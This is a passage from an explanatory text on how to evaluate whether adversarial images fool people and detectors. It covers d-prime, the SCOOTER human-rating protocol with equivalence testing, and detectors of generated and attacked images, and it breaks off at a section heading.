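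The size of such a gap depends partly on how readily people answer "modified". Psychologists separate this habit from the ability to see a difference with a measure called sensitivity, or d′ ("d-prime"):

$$d' = z(p_{\text{photo}}) - z(p_{\text{attacked}}),$$

where $p_{\text{photo}}$ and $p_{\text{attacked}}$ are the shares of photographs and of attacked images that raters call original, and $z(p)$ is the point on a standard normal curve that has a share $p$ of the curve below it.

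The formula comes from a simple model. Each image gives the rater an impression of how modified it looks, and the rater answers "modified" when the impression passes some threshold. The impressions vary from image to image along a normal curve, which has the same width for photographs and attacked images. In the example:

1. Participants called 8.5% of the photographs modified, so the threshold is $z(0.915) = 1.37$ standard deviations above the average photograph.
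2. They called 43% of the DiffAttack images modified, so the same threshold is only $z(0.57) = 0.18$ standard deviations above the average DiffAttack image.
3. The two averages are therefore $1.37 - 0.18 \approx 1.2$ standard deviations apart.

A d′ of 0 means people cannot tell the two kinds of image apart. The threshold cancels out in the subtraction, so d′ stays the same if people become more or less suspicious, but the fooling rate changes. With a d′ of 1.2, suspicious raters who call 70% of photographs original would call 25% of the DiffAttack images original, while trusting raters who call 98% of photographs original would call 80% of the DiffAttack images original. A fooling rate without the rate for photographs is therefore almost useless for judging whether people can detect an attack.

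Sensitivity also allows a rough comparison with the side-by-side studies. Under the same model, raters who see a photograph and an attacked image together choose the attacked one with probability

$$1 - \Phi\left(\frac{d'}{\sqrt{2}}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the share of the normal curve below a given point. For a d′ of 1.2, this is about 20%. DiffAttack's 57.0% thus corresponds to about 20% in a paired test, and stAdv's 47.01% corresponds to a d′ of only 0.11. The attack with the higher percentage was much easier to detect. The comparison is rough because the two studies used different images, people and viewing conditions, and because raters who see an image beside its own original have more to go on than the model assumes.

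### How much eight participants can settle

The reported percentages are consistent with 400 answers per group, for example if eight participants each judged 50 images. DiffAttack's 57.0% would then be 228 of 400 answers. If the answers were independent, the 34.5-point gap would have a margin of error of about 5.6 points, and the d′ of 1.2 would have a margin of about 0.2.

However, the answers are not independent, because each person gave 50 of them and some people look more closely than others. Suppose the gap between photographs and DiffAttack images differs from person to person with a standard deviation of 15 points. The margin of error from eight people is then about 12.5 points, so the average gap in the wider population could be from 22 to 47 points. The paper gives no results for individual participants, so the real spread is unknown.

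The 95% interval would exclude zero even if the participants differed much more from one another. In an extreme case, where four participants saw no difference and the other four each had a gap of 69 points, it would run from about 4 to 65 points. It is therefore fairly safe to conclude that people like these participants can detect DiffAttack images at a rate above chance, but the size of the effect is uncertain. Shaar and colleagues reasonably describe their study as a directional signal, not a definitive evaluation.

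The order of the attacks is also only partly settled. DiffAttack is far ahead of the others, but LTA and GI-FGSM differ by a single answer out of 400, which is too small a difference to rank them. The paper presents LTA as producing smooth changes that follow the structure of the image, unlike the grainy noise of pixel-limited attacks, yet participants called 81% of the LTA images modified. LTA was better at fooling classifiers. Its images made on ResNet-50 fooled nine classifiers 89.9% of the time on average, against 51.1% for DiffAttack.

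The study also did not ask participants to rate a control group of photographs that had passed through the autoencoder without being attacked. Shaar and colleagues did measure such images with automatic scores. Their LPIPS distance from the originals was 0.118, compared with 0.124 for DiffAttack images. The two pipelines are not identical, so the numbers cannot be subtracted. But they suggest that part of the 34.5-point gap may come from changes that people would notice in Stable Diffusion's reconstructions even without an attack. A sixth group of 50 reconstructed but unattacked images would have shown how large that part is.

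Dai and colleagues' user study of AdvDiff does not help here, because its participants looked for flipped labels and did not judge realism.

### When the comparison images are generated too

Poursaeed and colleagues included an unattacked control in their real-or-fake task. Workers judged 2,400 unattacked StyleGAN pictures, 2,400 with adversarial changes to the noise variables, 2,400 with adversarial changes to the style variables, and 2,400 real photographs. They labelled as real 74.7% of the unattacked StyleGAN pictures, 74.3% of those with noise changes, and 70.8% of those with style changes.

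The differences of 0.4 points for noise and 3.9 points for style estimate how much the attack reduced the images' perceived realism. With 2,400 images per group, the margin of error on each difference is about 2.5 points. The noise changes had no detectable effect, and the style changes had a small effect that is unlikely to be due to chance. The sensitivity index d′ between attacked and unattacked images is about 0.01 for noise and 0.12 for style.

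These results don't show how the images compare with photographs, because the paper does not give the rate at which workers labelled the 2,400 real photographs as real. The 74.7% is the rate for unattacked StyleGAN pictures, which may have visible faults of their own. If workers labelled 80% of the photographs as real, those pictures had a d′ of about 0.18 from photographs and were hard to detect. If the rate was 95%, the d′ was about 0.98 and they were fairly easy to detect. According to the abstract, human evaluation verified that the adversarial images were indistinguishable from natural ones. The published numbers support only the narrower claim that the attack adds little to any faults StyleGAN pictures already have.

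A human study of generated attacks should therefore include both real photographs and images generated without the attack, for the same reason that a table of image scores should.

### Rating scales

A yes-or-no question doesn't distinguish a hesitant answer from a certain one. *How Real Is Real?* (2024) proposes using a slider instead, in a 13-minute online study on the crowdsourcing site Prolific. The slider runs from −100 (completely certain the image is unmodified) to +100 (completely certain it is modified).

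The right comparison for this design is again with real photographs rated by the same people in the same session, rather than with the middle of the scale. Suppose that photographs average −40 and attacked images average −10. Raters lean towards "unmodified" for both, so a paper could report that people take the attacked images for real, even though they are 30 points less sure of it than for photographs. Having the same people rate both also helps because some people use the whole slider and others stay near the middle.

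Showing that people see the images as equivalent requires an equivalence test. A small difference between the two averages is not enough, since a study with few raters can easily miss a real difference.

For each combination of attack and victim model, *How Real Is Real?* proposes collecting at least ten ratings per image for 3,000 modified and 3,000 unmodified images. The images are divided into 60 sets of 100, so if each person rates one set, this takes 600 people a total of 130 hours. The plan is to start with this many ratings and use them to find out how few would be enough.

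### Viewing time and instructions

A two-second view mostly tests first impressions. It is long enough to notice a strange colour cast or heavy noise, but probably too short to notice that a dog has five legs or that the writing on a shop sign is nonsense. Diffusion models tend to make the second kind of error, so a short view may overstate the realism of diffusion attacks more than that of colour attacks. The studies by Xiao and colleagues and by Bhattad and colleagues gave people plenty of time to answer, but only after the images had disappeared. Shaar and colleagues do not report a viewing time.

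How long raters should see each image depends on the claim being tested. Two seconds is reasonable for an image that a driver or someone scrolling through a feed will pass quickly. If the claim is that a careful person would accept the image as real, raters need as much time as they want. An evaluator who wants to support both claims can run both conditions with different people. Display size also matters, since enlarging a small image makes it blurry and shrinking a large one hides its faults.

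The wording of the question changes what people look for. When asked "Which image is more realistic?", people may favor a sharp, well-lit picture. When asked "Is this image original or modified?", they look for signs of editing, which ordinary photographs also contain because many people filter and crop their pictures. Fazlija and colleagues instruct raters to assume that every real image is an unmodified photograph of a real-world object. This definition is clearer than "real" alone, but some of the web photographs used as real images may have been edited. Some "modified" answers for clean photographs are therefore expected, which is another reason to measure their rate instead of assuming it is zero.

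People also adjust to the mix of images they see. In the study by Shaar and colleagues, 200 of the 250 images came from attacks, and 150 of those 200 came from attacks that participants detected at least four times out of five. After seeing many images with obvious noise, a participant may come to think that "modified" means "noisy" and judge the cleaner DiffAttack images to be unmodified. The 57.0% might have been lower in a study with only photographs and DiffAttack images. An evaluator can test for this by showing different mixes to different groups of raters.

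### Choosing the raters

Careless participants make it easier to support the claim that an attack is hard to detect, whereas in most experiments they make the researchers' claim harder to support. Suppose that attentive raters choose the attacked image as the real one in 20% of side-by-side trials, and that 30% of the raters click at random. The overall figure rises to 29%, and the attack looks harder to detect than it is. In the single-image design, random clicking also narrows the gap between photographs and attacked images.

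Researchers have used several safeguards against careless answers. Bhattad and colleagues excluded workers who finished in under 30 seconds. Fazlija and colleagues warn participants that the study contains checks for honest and complete work. *How Real Is Real?* adds an entry test with six pairs of images, one modified and one unmodified, and admits only people who identify the modified image in at least five pairs. Someone who guesses on every pair still has a 7/64 chance of passing, or about 11%.

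An entry test also changes which people the result describes, because those who pass are better than average at spotting the kinds of modification in the test. If the test pairs show recoloured photographs, it selects people who are alert to colour. *How Real Is Real?* treats colour as the main thing that unrestricted attacks change, and a test built on that idea would do little to identify people who can spot a redrawn hand or a melted background. For diffusion attacks, the pairs should include some diffusion edits made with an attack that is not in the main study. The evaluator should fix the rules for excluding people before collecting data, and should never exclude anyone because of their answers on the attacked images being tested.

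Adding raters reduces the margin of error more than showing each rater more images. With the same assumed spread of 15 points between people, the margin of error on the gap falls from 12.5 points with eight raters to about 5.6 with 30 and about 3 with 100. Having the original eight judge ten times as many images would leave it close to 12.5.

### Choosing the images they see

The evaluator should draw the images at random from the sets scored in other ways, and the paper should state whether the sample includes failed attacks. Shaar and colleagues sampled 50 images per attack but do not report whether all of them fooled a classifier, or which of the three stand-in classifiers the attacks used. Fifty images is also a small sample, because some photographs hide an edit much better than others. If the rate at which each image fools people has a standard deviation of 30 points, which is plausible,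 the choice of 50 images alone gives a margin of error of about 8.5 points.

Comparing attacks is easier if they all edit the same photographs, but then a rater may see the same scene several times. A rater who has seen both a clean photograph of a church and an attacked copy can compare them from memory, which makes a single-image study closer to a paired one. Shaar and colleagues do not report whether their five groups of images used the same photographs.

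An evaluator can avoid showing a rater the same scene more than once by rotating the versions. With 300 photographs and six versions of each (the clean photograph, an unattacked control and four attacks), the evaluator splits the photographs into six blocks of 50 and the raters into six groups. The first group sees block one clean, block two as the control, block three with the first attack, and so on. For each later group, the evaluator shifts every block to the next version. Every rater then sees 300 different scenes, 50 in each version, and every photograph appears in all six versions across the groups.

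## Testing whether adversarial images pass as unmodified: the SCOOTER study

Shaar and colleagues showed with eight participants that people notice some attacks, but showing that people do not notice an attack requires many more ratings and a different statistical test. SCOOTER (Systemizing Confusion Over Observations To Evaluate Realness) is a protocol for collecting and testing such ratings. *How Real Is Real?* described a prototype in 2024. In 2025, Fazlija and colleagues reported results from a revised version, in which 346 participants rated images from six attacks.

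### How one study runs

A SCOOTER study covers one attack on one victim model, and each participant goes through the same stages:

1. Researchers recruit people on Prolific, whose filters admit only those who report fluent English and normal colour vision. Prolific does not announce these requirements, so people have less reason to misreport.
2. Participants look at five images made of coloured dots, like the plates that doctors use to test colour vision. Four contain a digit and one contains none. A single wrong answer ends the study.
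3. They read an explanation of what counts as modified and then take a comprehension check, the same entry test as in the prototype: they have to pick out the modified image in at least five of six pairs.
4. They rate 106 images in random order: 50 photographs, 50 images with which the attack fooled the victim, and six attention checks. Researchers discard the ratings of anyone who fails two or more checks.

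The scale has five options: definitely modified (−2), probably modified (−1), unsure (0), probably real (+1) and definitely real (+2). It replaces the prototype's slider. Participants set their own pace and can go back to earlier images. They spent an average of 5.9 to 8.4 seconds on each image, depending on the attack.

The results exclude almost half of the 673 people who signed up for the six studies. Of those excluded, 104 failed the colour check, 117 failed the comprehension check, 25 failed the attention checks, and 81 withdrew, never started or had technical problems. The number who failed the colour check is surprisingly high, because all of them had told Prolific that they were not colour-blind. Fazlija and colleagues noticed that many of them never chose "I don't see a digit", which suggests that some were careless rather than colour-blind. After the first study, the researchers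 made this option more prominent in the instructions.

They also made the comprehension check easier by dropping photographs and modified images that participants in the first study had often misjudged. In the third study, they let seven people who had recognised only four of the six pairs continue to the ratings. Including them would have moved the average for attacked images from −1.674 to −1.650 and the average for photographs from 0.919 to 0.890, so the exact pass mark seems to matter little, at least for an attack as visible as the one in that study.

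Participants who finish receive £2.70 for about 18 minutes, a rate of £9 an hour. Those who fail the colour check receive £0.10, those who fail the comprehension check £0.90, and those who fail the attention checks £1.73. For the ACA study, these payments come to about £166. Fazlija and colleagues put the full cost of a study at about £215, and the platform's fee probably makes up most of the difference. The prototype planned for 690 people per attack at £7.60 an hour, which would have cost about £1,140 before fees. (Ratings by GPT-4o, a multimodal language model, would cost under $5 per attack, but it consistently recognised only four of the six attacks.)

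### The photographs and the ratings

Real photographs that already look edited would get lower ratings and make an attack look better than it is. Fazlija and colleagues therefore built their own set of photographs from ImageNet's 50,000 validation images. They first removed images that show no ImageNet object or more than one, which left 39,394. For each class, they then took up to five images that the victim model classified correctly with the highest confidence. They inspected these by hand, removing or cropping pictures with watermarks, coloured frames, filters or visible noise, and removing collages and computer-rendered objects. They kept up to three photographs per class, for a total of 2,966.

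They rejected the most common alternative, photographs from a 2017 competition on adversarial attacks, because some have watermarks, colour filters or artificial backgrounds. Many attack papers use these photographs, so evaluators should inspect them before showing them to raters as "real".

Choosing the photographs that the victim model classifies most confidently probably also selects the hardest ones to attack, so an attack may have to change them more than it would change an average photograph.

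Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues offer the photographs, attacked images and all the ratings on the project's website under a licence that permits reuse, together with the browser-based rating form and analysis scripts. The collection contains 17,300 ratings of photographs and 17,300 of attacked images, which is plenty for comparing averages but not for judging single images. The 3,050 ratings of NCF images cover 1,839 images, an average of fewer than two each. AdvPP has about ten per image because it produced only 241 successful images.

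### Why "no significant difference" does not mean "equal"

An ordinary significance test assumes that two averages are equal and measures how surprising the data would be if they were. A small p-value, usually one below 0.05, is evidence of a difference. A large p-value does not show that the averages are equal, because a very small study can produce one even when they differ substantially.

If a researcher asks five friends to rate some images, and photographs score 0.5 points higher than attacked images with a standard error of 0.4, the difference is not significant (p = 0.21). But a true gap of 1.2 points would also fit these data. If a non-significant result counted as proof of invisibility, a researcher could make almost any attack pass by recruiting fewer people.

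An equivalence test reverses the burden of proof. The researcher fixes a margin in advance, assumes that the true gap is at least that large, and tries to reject the assumption. Fazlija and colleagues use the standard method, called TOST (two one-sided tests), with a margin of 0.2 points. Let $\Delta$ be the average rating of photographs minus the average rating of attacked images, and let $SE$ be its standard error. The two tests use

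$$t_L = \frac{\Delta + 0.2}{SE}, \qquad t_U = \frac{\Delta - 0.2}{SE}.$$

The first test's null hypothesis is that people rate attacked images as more real than photographs by at least 0.2. A $t_L$ above about 1.645 rejects it. The second test's null hypothesis is that people rate photographs higher by at least 0.2, and a $t_U$ below about −1.645 rejects it. The images count as equivalent only if both null hypotheses are rejected, so each test can use the usual 0.05 threshold while the chance of wrongly declaring equivalence stays at or below 5%.

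Three hypothetical results show how this differs from the ordinary test. The first two come from large studies, and the third from the study with five friends.

| $\Delta$ | $SE$ | $t_L$ | $t_U$ | Ordinary test | Equivalence test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.05 | 6.0 | −2.0 | significant difference (p = 0.046) | passes (larger p = 0.023) |
| 0.15 | 0.05 | 7.0 | −1.0 | significant difference (p = 0.003) | fails (larger p = 0.16) |
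| 0.50 | 0.40 | 1.75 | 0.75 | no significant difference (p = 0.21) | fails (larger p = 0.77) |

In the first case, people see a slight difference, but the study shows that it is smaller than the margin. In the second, the measured gap is also inside the margin, but the data are consistent with a true gap of up to about 0.23, which is outside it. Equivalently, one can calculate the 90% confidence interval for the gap and check that it lies entirely between −0.2 and +0.2. The intervals are 0.02 to 0.18 in the first case and 0.07 to 0.23 in the second.

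The standard error needs some care because one person's ratings are not independent, and neither are several people's ratings of the same image. SCOOTER's analysis script deals with this by fitting a mixed-effects model. In its simplest form, such a model treats the rating $r_{pi}$ that person $p$ gives to image $i$ as

$$r_{pi} = \beta_0 + \beta_1 m_i + u_p + v_i + e_{pi},$$

where $m_i$ is 1 for a photograph and 0 for an attacked image, $u_p$ is how trusting the person is in general, $v_i$ is how real that particular image looks compared with others of its kind, and $e_{pi}$ is leftover noise. The estimate of $\beta_1$ is the gap $\Delta$, and its standard error goes into the two tests. A fuller version also lets the gap vary from person to person, since some people are better at spotting an attack.

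### Where the margin and the 50 raters come from

Fazlija and colleagues chose the sample size and the margin after the first three studies. For each study, they drew 50 million random subsets of 50 participants and calculated the average ratings in each subset. The averages for photographs had a standard deviation of 0.026 to 0.036, which they took as evidence that 50 participants are enough. In the most variable study, the average ranged from 0.748 to 1.114, always within 0.2 of the overall value of 0.921, so they set the margin at 0.2.

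The subsets overlap heavily, which makes results from 50 participants look more reliable than they are. Any two groups of 50 drawn from 61 people share at least 39 of them. Drawing $n$ people from a pool of $N$ without replacement shrinks the variation by a factor of $\sqrt{1 - n/N}$, which is 0.42 for 61 people and 0.57 for the 74 people in the first study. Dividing the reported figures by these factors gives 0.06 to 0.07, about twice the reported variation, which is what one would expect from new groups of 50.

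Fifty people can still be enough to confirm that an attack is invisible. If raters cannot tell adversarial images from unmodified ones, a trusting person will rate both kinds highly and a suspicious person will rate both low, so these habits do not affect the difference between the average ratings. Single ratings of photographs had a standard deviation of about 1.3. With 2,500 ratings of each kind, the standard error of the difference would be about 0.04, and a measured difference of up to about 0.14 would pass. This assumes that the attack has produced many different images.

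The margin of 0.2 is harder to defend, because it comes from the noise in the measurement. An equivalence margin should be the smallest difference that would matter in practice, which can't be determined from the variation between random groups of raters. The range across the 50 million random draws also depends on the number of draws. Still, 0.2 is fairly strict. It corresponds to raters lowering one rating in five by a single step, or about 0.15 standard deviations, far less than the d′ of 1.2 for DiffAttack in Shaar and colleagues' study. An evaluator can therefore justify using the same margin, but should do so because it is small, not because it matches the noise.

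### What 346 people thought of six attacks

Fazlija and colleagues tested the three colour attacks first, with 74, 61 and 61 participants, and then the three diffusion attacks, with 50 each. The DiffAttack they tested is almost certainly DiffAttack (Chen). The last column is calculated by subtraction.

| Attack | Success rate on the victim | Attacked images | Photographs | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
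| SemanticAdv | 14.2% | −1.063 | 0.921 | 1.98 |
| cAdv | 30.8% | −1.674 | 0.919 | 2.59 |
| NCF | 92.2% | −1.687 | 1.029 | 2.72 |
| DiffAttack | 45.2% | −1.386 | 1.000 | 2.39 |
| AdvPP | 8.1% | −0.519 | 0.587 | 1.11 |
| ACA | 42.8% | −1.155 | 0.715 | 1.87 |

None of the six attacks passed. Even the smallest gap, for AdvPP, is more than five times the margin. In every study, the first test succeeded and the second failed with a p-value of 1.000. Fazlija and colleagues conclude from the failed tests that the gap is larger than 0.2. The conclusion is right, because a one-sided p-value of 1.000 means that the reverse test, which assumes a gap of at most 0.2, would give a p-value close to zero. A failed test alone would not show this, just as a non-significant difference does not show equality.

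The results only partly supported Fazlija and colleagues' expectation that more sophisticated attacks would produce more convincing images. SemanticAdv, the simplest of the six attacks, got higher ratings than all the others except AdvPP. ACA is slightly ahead of SemanticAdv when measured by the gap, though Fazlija and colleagues call the two comparable.

The attacks change images in different ways. SemanticAdv tends to turn pictures greyish, cAdv adds patches of colour, and NCF often recolours the whole image strongly. DiffAttack mostly changes edges in the background, which can make textures unnaturally smooth or garble text. AdvPP sharpens edges slightly and deforms objects in the background. ACA makes a new picture in which the main object often looks abstract.

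The ranking favours attacks that rarely succeed, because participants rated only successful images. AdvPP's rating is based on the 241 of 2,966 photographs on which it fooled the victim model. NCF fooled the model on 92.2% of the photographs, and participants rated 1,839 of those images, so its rating probably includes many more photographs that are difficult to attack. SemanticAdv, with a success rate of only 14.2%, has the same advantage as AdvPP. Fazlija and colleagues ran the attacks with the settings from the original papers and did not adjust them to equal success rates. The study shows clearly that all six attacks are visible under these conditions, but it is weaker evidence about which is the least visible.

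Participants also did not identify the object in each image, so the ratings do not measure label validity. An ACA image with a very abstract main object could get a decent rating even if the object is not recognizable as its labeled class.

### Why photographs looked less real beside AdvPP and ACA

Participants in all six studies rated photographs from the same set. The average rating was about 0.97 in four studies, but 0.715 when the photographs were shown alongside ACA images and 0.587 alongside AdvPP images. Chance is unlikely to explain these drops, since the AdvPP drop is more than five times the 0.06 to 0.07 difference estimated above between groups of 50 people.

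Fazlija and colleagues think that raters became less certain about all the images. An NCF image with a bright red tint is easy to recognise, and a photograph without one looks unmodified by comparison. With AdvPP images, raters have to look for small signs, such as an overly sharp edge or a strange shape in the background, which ordinary photographs sometimes have too. The time raters spent supports this explanation, as they took 8.3 and 8.4 seconds per image in the AdvPP and ACA studies, compared with 5.9 to 6.6 seconds in the others.

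Ratings from different SCOOTER studies are therefore not quite on the same scale. Comparing AdvPP's −0.519 with the 1.029 that photographs received in the NCF study would give a gap of 1.55 instead of 1.11.

Because of this effect, passing the equivalence test would mean only that people trust the attacked images as much as the photographs in the same mix. If an attack were truly invisible, raters might doubt every image and give both kinds an average rating close to 0. The attack would pass, although people would not be confident that either kind is real.

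### A victim that is hard to fool

The attacks in all six studies target a hardened ResNet-50. Fazlija and colleagues chose this model because small pixel changes rarely fool it, so attacks have to make larger ones. They consider it a more demanding test and a better stand-in for a deliberately secured classifier.

Most papers on unrestricted attacks, however, claim that their images look natural when the target is an ordinary classifier, which much smaller changes may be enough to fool. Fazlija and colleagues acknowledge that the colour changes in their images are stronger than in the examples printed in the original papers. They say this may be because they attacked a hardened classifier or because the original papers showed their best examples.

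SCOOTER's reply is that the visibility of an attack depends little on which classifier was attacked. The study tested every attacked image on four ordinary classifiers, counted how many it fooled, and compared this count with the image's average rating. The rank correlation, which is 1 when one quantity always rises with the other and −1 when it always falls, was between −0.16 and 0.08 for all six attacks. The strongest correlation was −0.16, for DiffAttack, whose images tended to look slightly more modified when they fooled more classifiers.

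This correlation does not settle the question, because the researchers made all the images to fool the hardened model. It is based on whether those images also fool other classifiers, so it doesn't show what the images would have looked like if the attack had only needed to fool an ordinary one. For SemanticAdv, 92% of the images fooled none of the four ordinary classifiers, so there was hardly any variation to correlate. Repeating the studies with an ordinary ResNet-50 would answer the question directly. Fazlija and colleagues say they did not do this because of the cost, which would be about $1,750 for new ratings of all six attacks, plus the computing time, which they estimate at 124 hours on a graphics processor for ACA alone.

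Shaar and colleagues' results suggest that the choice of victim model could greatly affect whether people judge adversarial images to be modified. Their eight participants called 57% of DiffAttack images original, while SCOOTER's raters gave DiffAttack an average between "probably modified" and "definitely modified". The studies also used different instructions and raters, so the victim model may explain only part of the gap.

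### Raters who know what to look for

SCOOTER participants are primed to look for modifications before they rate any images. The instructions list filters, recoloured areas, added or removed objects, noise, greyscale and unusually sharp edges as modifications, and show examples of most of these. Two examples closely match attacks in the study. The greyscale picture resembles the output of SemanticAdv, which tends to make pictures greyish, and the picture with sharpened edges resembles the output of AdvPP, which also sharpens edges. Participants also know that a leaderboard ranks them by the number of images they judge correctly.

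People who come across an image on a website have had no such training. A SCOOTER result therefore describes fairly alert viewers, and an attack that failed in the study might still go unnoticed by casual ones. An attack that passed with these raters would very likely pass with inattentive people too.

Participants judge whether someone has modified a photograph, but a picture can look modified without looking fake. For example, a viewer may recognise a heavily filtered holiday photo as edited and still believe the scene is real. SCOOTER is therefore too strict for a researcher who only wants to claim that an attacked image looks like something people post online. The question also fits synthesised adversarial images less well, since they have no original photograph to modify. An evaluator could replace "modified" with "generated or modified" and change the examples to match.

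Two further gaps matter most for diffusion attacks. Fazlija and colleagues did not test photographs that had passed through the diffusion model without being attacked, so nobody knows how raters would have judged them. They also kept the photographs at their original dimensions, while DiffAttack worked at 224 by 224 pixels and AdvPP at 256 by 256. If the rating form did not correct for this difference, participants could have recognised some attacked images by their shape or blurriness. Giving both kinds of image the same dimensions would remove this doubt.

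The participants had a median age of 29 and were most often South African, a bias that Fazlija and colleagues acknowledge. They checked the ratings by age group, sex and time of day, and found no group whose answers would change the conclusion, though ratings in the AdvPP study varied more with the time of day. Younger people may be better at noticing filters, which would make the gaps somewhat larger than in the general population. But a gap of 1.1 points or more would have to shrink by over 80% to reach the margin, so age is unlikely to change the overall result.

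### A seventh study, and how many images an attack must produce

Not all later papers have adopted the protocol. Shaar and colleagues, for instance, used their own smaller design in 2026. Fazlija and colleagues added a seventh study, on an attack called GA-DMI-FSA, which works without access to the classifier it targets. It makes its images using a group of other classifiers and stops as soon as a separate group is fooled, to keep the changes small.

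The 50 participants rated the attacked images −0.518 on average and the photographs 0.487. The attacked images scored about as well as AdvPP's. The photographs received their lowest rating of all seven studies, which fits the explanation that subtle attacks make people doubt every image they see. The equivalence test failed again. The attack fooled the hardened victim model with only 108 of 2,966 images, or 3.6%.

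The two p-values, 0.0000002 and 0.99985, imply a standard error of about 0.21 on the gap of 1.01. With a margin of 0.2, a study can pass the equivalence test only if the standard error is below about 0.12, so this one would have failed even if the measured gap had been exactly zero. Part of the error comes from differences in how well people spot the attack, and this part would be smaller for an attack that nobody could see. Another part probably comes from using only 108 images. Each received about 23 ratings, and more raters would not have shown how other images from the same attack would look. To demonstrate equivalence, an evaluator should therefore run the attack on enough photographs to get at least several hundred successes before paying raters.

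## Testing whether detectors flag the images

SCOOTER asked people whether an image looked modified. Websites and security systems are more likely to use software, which can respond to patterns that people cannot see. AI-image detectors distinguish generated pictures from photographs, while adversarial-input detectors distinguish inputs built to mislead a classifier from ordinary ones. A diffusion attack can leave traces of both generation and adversarial manipulation in the same image, so a flag alone doesn't show what triggered the detector.

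### Traces of the generator

Many generators enlarge a small grid of numbers step by step to the size of the picture, which leaves faint repeating patterns. In *On the Detection of Synthetic Images Generated by Diffusion Models*, Corvi, Cozzolino and colleagues (2022) made these patterns visible by removing the scene content from 1,000 images per generator with a denoising filter, averaging what was left, and computing the Fourier transform, in which regular patterns appear as peaks. The peaks were strong for the GANs, Latent Diffusion and Stable Diffusion, and much weaker for two other diffusion models, ADM and DALL-E 2.

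Five AI-image detectors recur in the tests below:

- CNN-Detection is a ResNet-50 trained to separate photographs from images by a single GAN, ProGAN. The training set includes blurred and compressed copies, so that the classifier relies less on detail that ordinary handling destroys.
- LGrad passes the image through a pretrained network, computes how the output would change with each pixel, and trains a classifier on the resulting map instead of the picture.
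- The Universal detector, also called UnivFD, takes CLIP's features unchanged and puts a simple classifier on top of them.
- DIRE passes the image through a diffusion model and back, and trains a classifier on the reconstruction error.
- AEROBLADE also uses reconstruction error, but only from the autoencoder of a latent diffusion model. It needs a threshold but no training.

Jiang, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *Fragile Reconstruction*, write the last two as

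$$\phi_{\text{DIRE}}(x) = |x - R(I(x))|, \qquad \phi_{\text{AEROBLADE}}(x) = \text{LPIPS}\big(x, D(E(x))\big).$$

Here $I$ turns the image $x$ into noise by DDIM inversion and $R$ denoises it again, while $E$ and $D$ are the autoencoder's encoder and decoder. DIRE produces a map with one error per pixel and colour channel, and AEROBLADE produces a single number. In both cases, generated images should have the smaller error, because a model most accurately reproduces the kind of picture it can generate. In *FIND*, Li, Feng and colleagues (2026) offer a statistical version of this idea as a hypothesis. They treat each kind of image as a mixture of bell curves and assume that photographs need far more curves, so a model with a limited number fits photographs worse.

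DiffAttack (Chen) images come directly from Stable Diffusion's decoder, so AEROBLADE should give them a low error. But it should also give a low error to the unattacked control, which comes from the same decoder.

These detectors vary widely in accuracy on ordinary generated images. *A Difference-in-Difference Approach to Detecting AI-Generated Images* (2026) compares several of them after training on ImageNet photographs and ADM images. On ImageNet test pictures, DIRE was right 99.4% of the time, the Universal detector 82.8% and AEROBLADE 44.0%. AEROBLADE probably scored low because of the set-up, since ADM works directly on pixels and has no autoencoder, so a threshold chosen with ADM images has little meaning for AEROBLADE. Even on Stable Diffusion images, it was right only 37.0% of the time.

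Differences in file format can make a detector look better than it is. Corvi and colleagues point out that cameras compress photographs as JPEG, which leaves marks in the image, while researchers often store generated images as uncompressed PNG files. A detector can then separate the two groups by their compression marks. Saving all the images in the same way removes this shortcut.

### Traces of the attack

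Adversarial-input detectors start from the assumption that an attack pushes an image away from ordinary images in some measurable respect. Local intrinsic dimensionality (LID) looks for this inside the victim model. The detector takes the activations that the image produces in one layer and finds the distances $r_1, \dots, r_k$ to the nearest $k$ ordinary images, from closest to farthest. It then computes

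$$\text{LID}(x) = -\left(\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \ln\frac{r_i}{r_k}\right)^{-1}.$$

The result is about 3.1 for neighbours at distances 2, 3 and 4, and about 19 for neighbours at 3.6, 3.8 and 4. The value is high when an image has no close neighbours and many at roughly the same distance, which is more typical of attacked images. A classifier combines the values from several layers.

EPS-AD uses a diffusion model instead of the victim. It adds different amounts of noise to the image and, at each noise level, computes the diffusion model's score, the direction of change that would make the noisy image more probable. It then averages these scores and measures how far the average lies from those of natural images, using a kernel distance similar to KID. SPAD needs no attacked images because it trains a classifier to separate real face photographs from artificially perturbed copies.

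Wang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting Adversarial Data Using Perturbation Forgery*, extend this idea beyond faces. Their training procedure has four steps:

1. Run a simple attack called FGSM, which changes every pixel by a fixed amount in the direction that raises the classifier's error. Subtract the originals from 1,000 attacked images and estimate the mean and covariance of the noise.
2. For each batch of training images, shift the mean and covariance at random and draw new noise from the shifted distribution.
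3. Keep this noise only at sharp edges inside the parts of the picture that stand out or that matter to a classifier.
4. Add the noise to half of the photographs in the batch and train a network to tell them from the other half.

Wang and colleagues justify the random shifts with a theorem that the noise distributions of all attacks under the same kind of pixel limit lie close together. A detector trained on enough variations of one attack would then also detect the others. The theorem does not apply to attacks without a pixel limit, so only experiments can show whether the detector works on them.

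### AUROC and the false-alarm rate

Most detector studies report AUROC, which summarises a detector's performance across all thresholds in one number and does not depend on how many attacked images the test includes. However, anyone using a detector has to choose one threshold.

Corvi and colleagues found that CNN-Detection had an AUROC of 0.967 on images from the generator EG3D, but its accuracy at the standard threshold of 0.5 was only 59.2%, compared with 50% for guessing. The detector usually ranked generated images above photographs, but it gave most of the generated images scores below the threshold. If it raised hardly any false alarms, it caught fewer than one in five generated images. In another of their tests, resetting the threshold with just two real and two generated images per generator raised the average accuracy of a combined detector from 64.5% to 87.8%, while the AUROC stayed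 at 0.941. This method works only if the tester already has example images from the generator.

Detectors with the same AUROC can also perform very differently in use. Suppose detector A recognises half of the attacked images with certainty and guesses on the rest. Its AUROC is $0.5 \times 1 + 0.5 \times 0.5 = 0.75$. Detector B also has an AUROC of 0.75, but its scores for photographs and attacked images follow two overlapping normal curves of equal width. If each detector may flag at most 1% of photographs, A catches about 50% of the attacked images and B catches about 8%.

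A paper should report the share of attacked images caught at a fixed false-alarm rate, such as 1%, next to the AUROC. The evaluator chooses the threshold on one set of photographs and measures the false alarms on another. For a 1% rate and 2,000 photographs in the first set, the threshold is the score that only 20 of them exceed.

A detection rate should be reported with a false-alarm rate. In *Adversarial Examples are Misaligned in Diffusion Model Manifolds*, Lorenz, Durall and Keuper (2024) tested a version of their detector that caught 98.2% of images attacked with PGD at a limit of 1/255. It also flagged 92.3% of the clean photographs, so its overall accuracy was 53%.

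### Seven detectors on GAN and diffusion attacks

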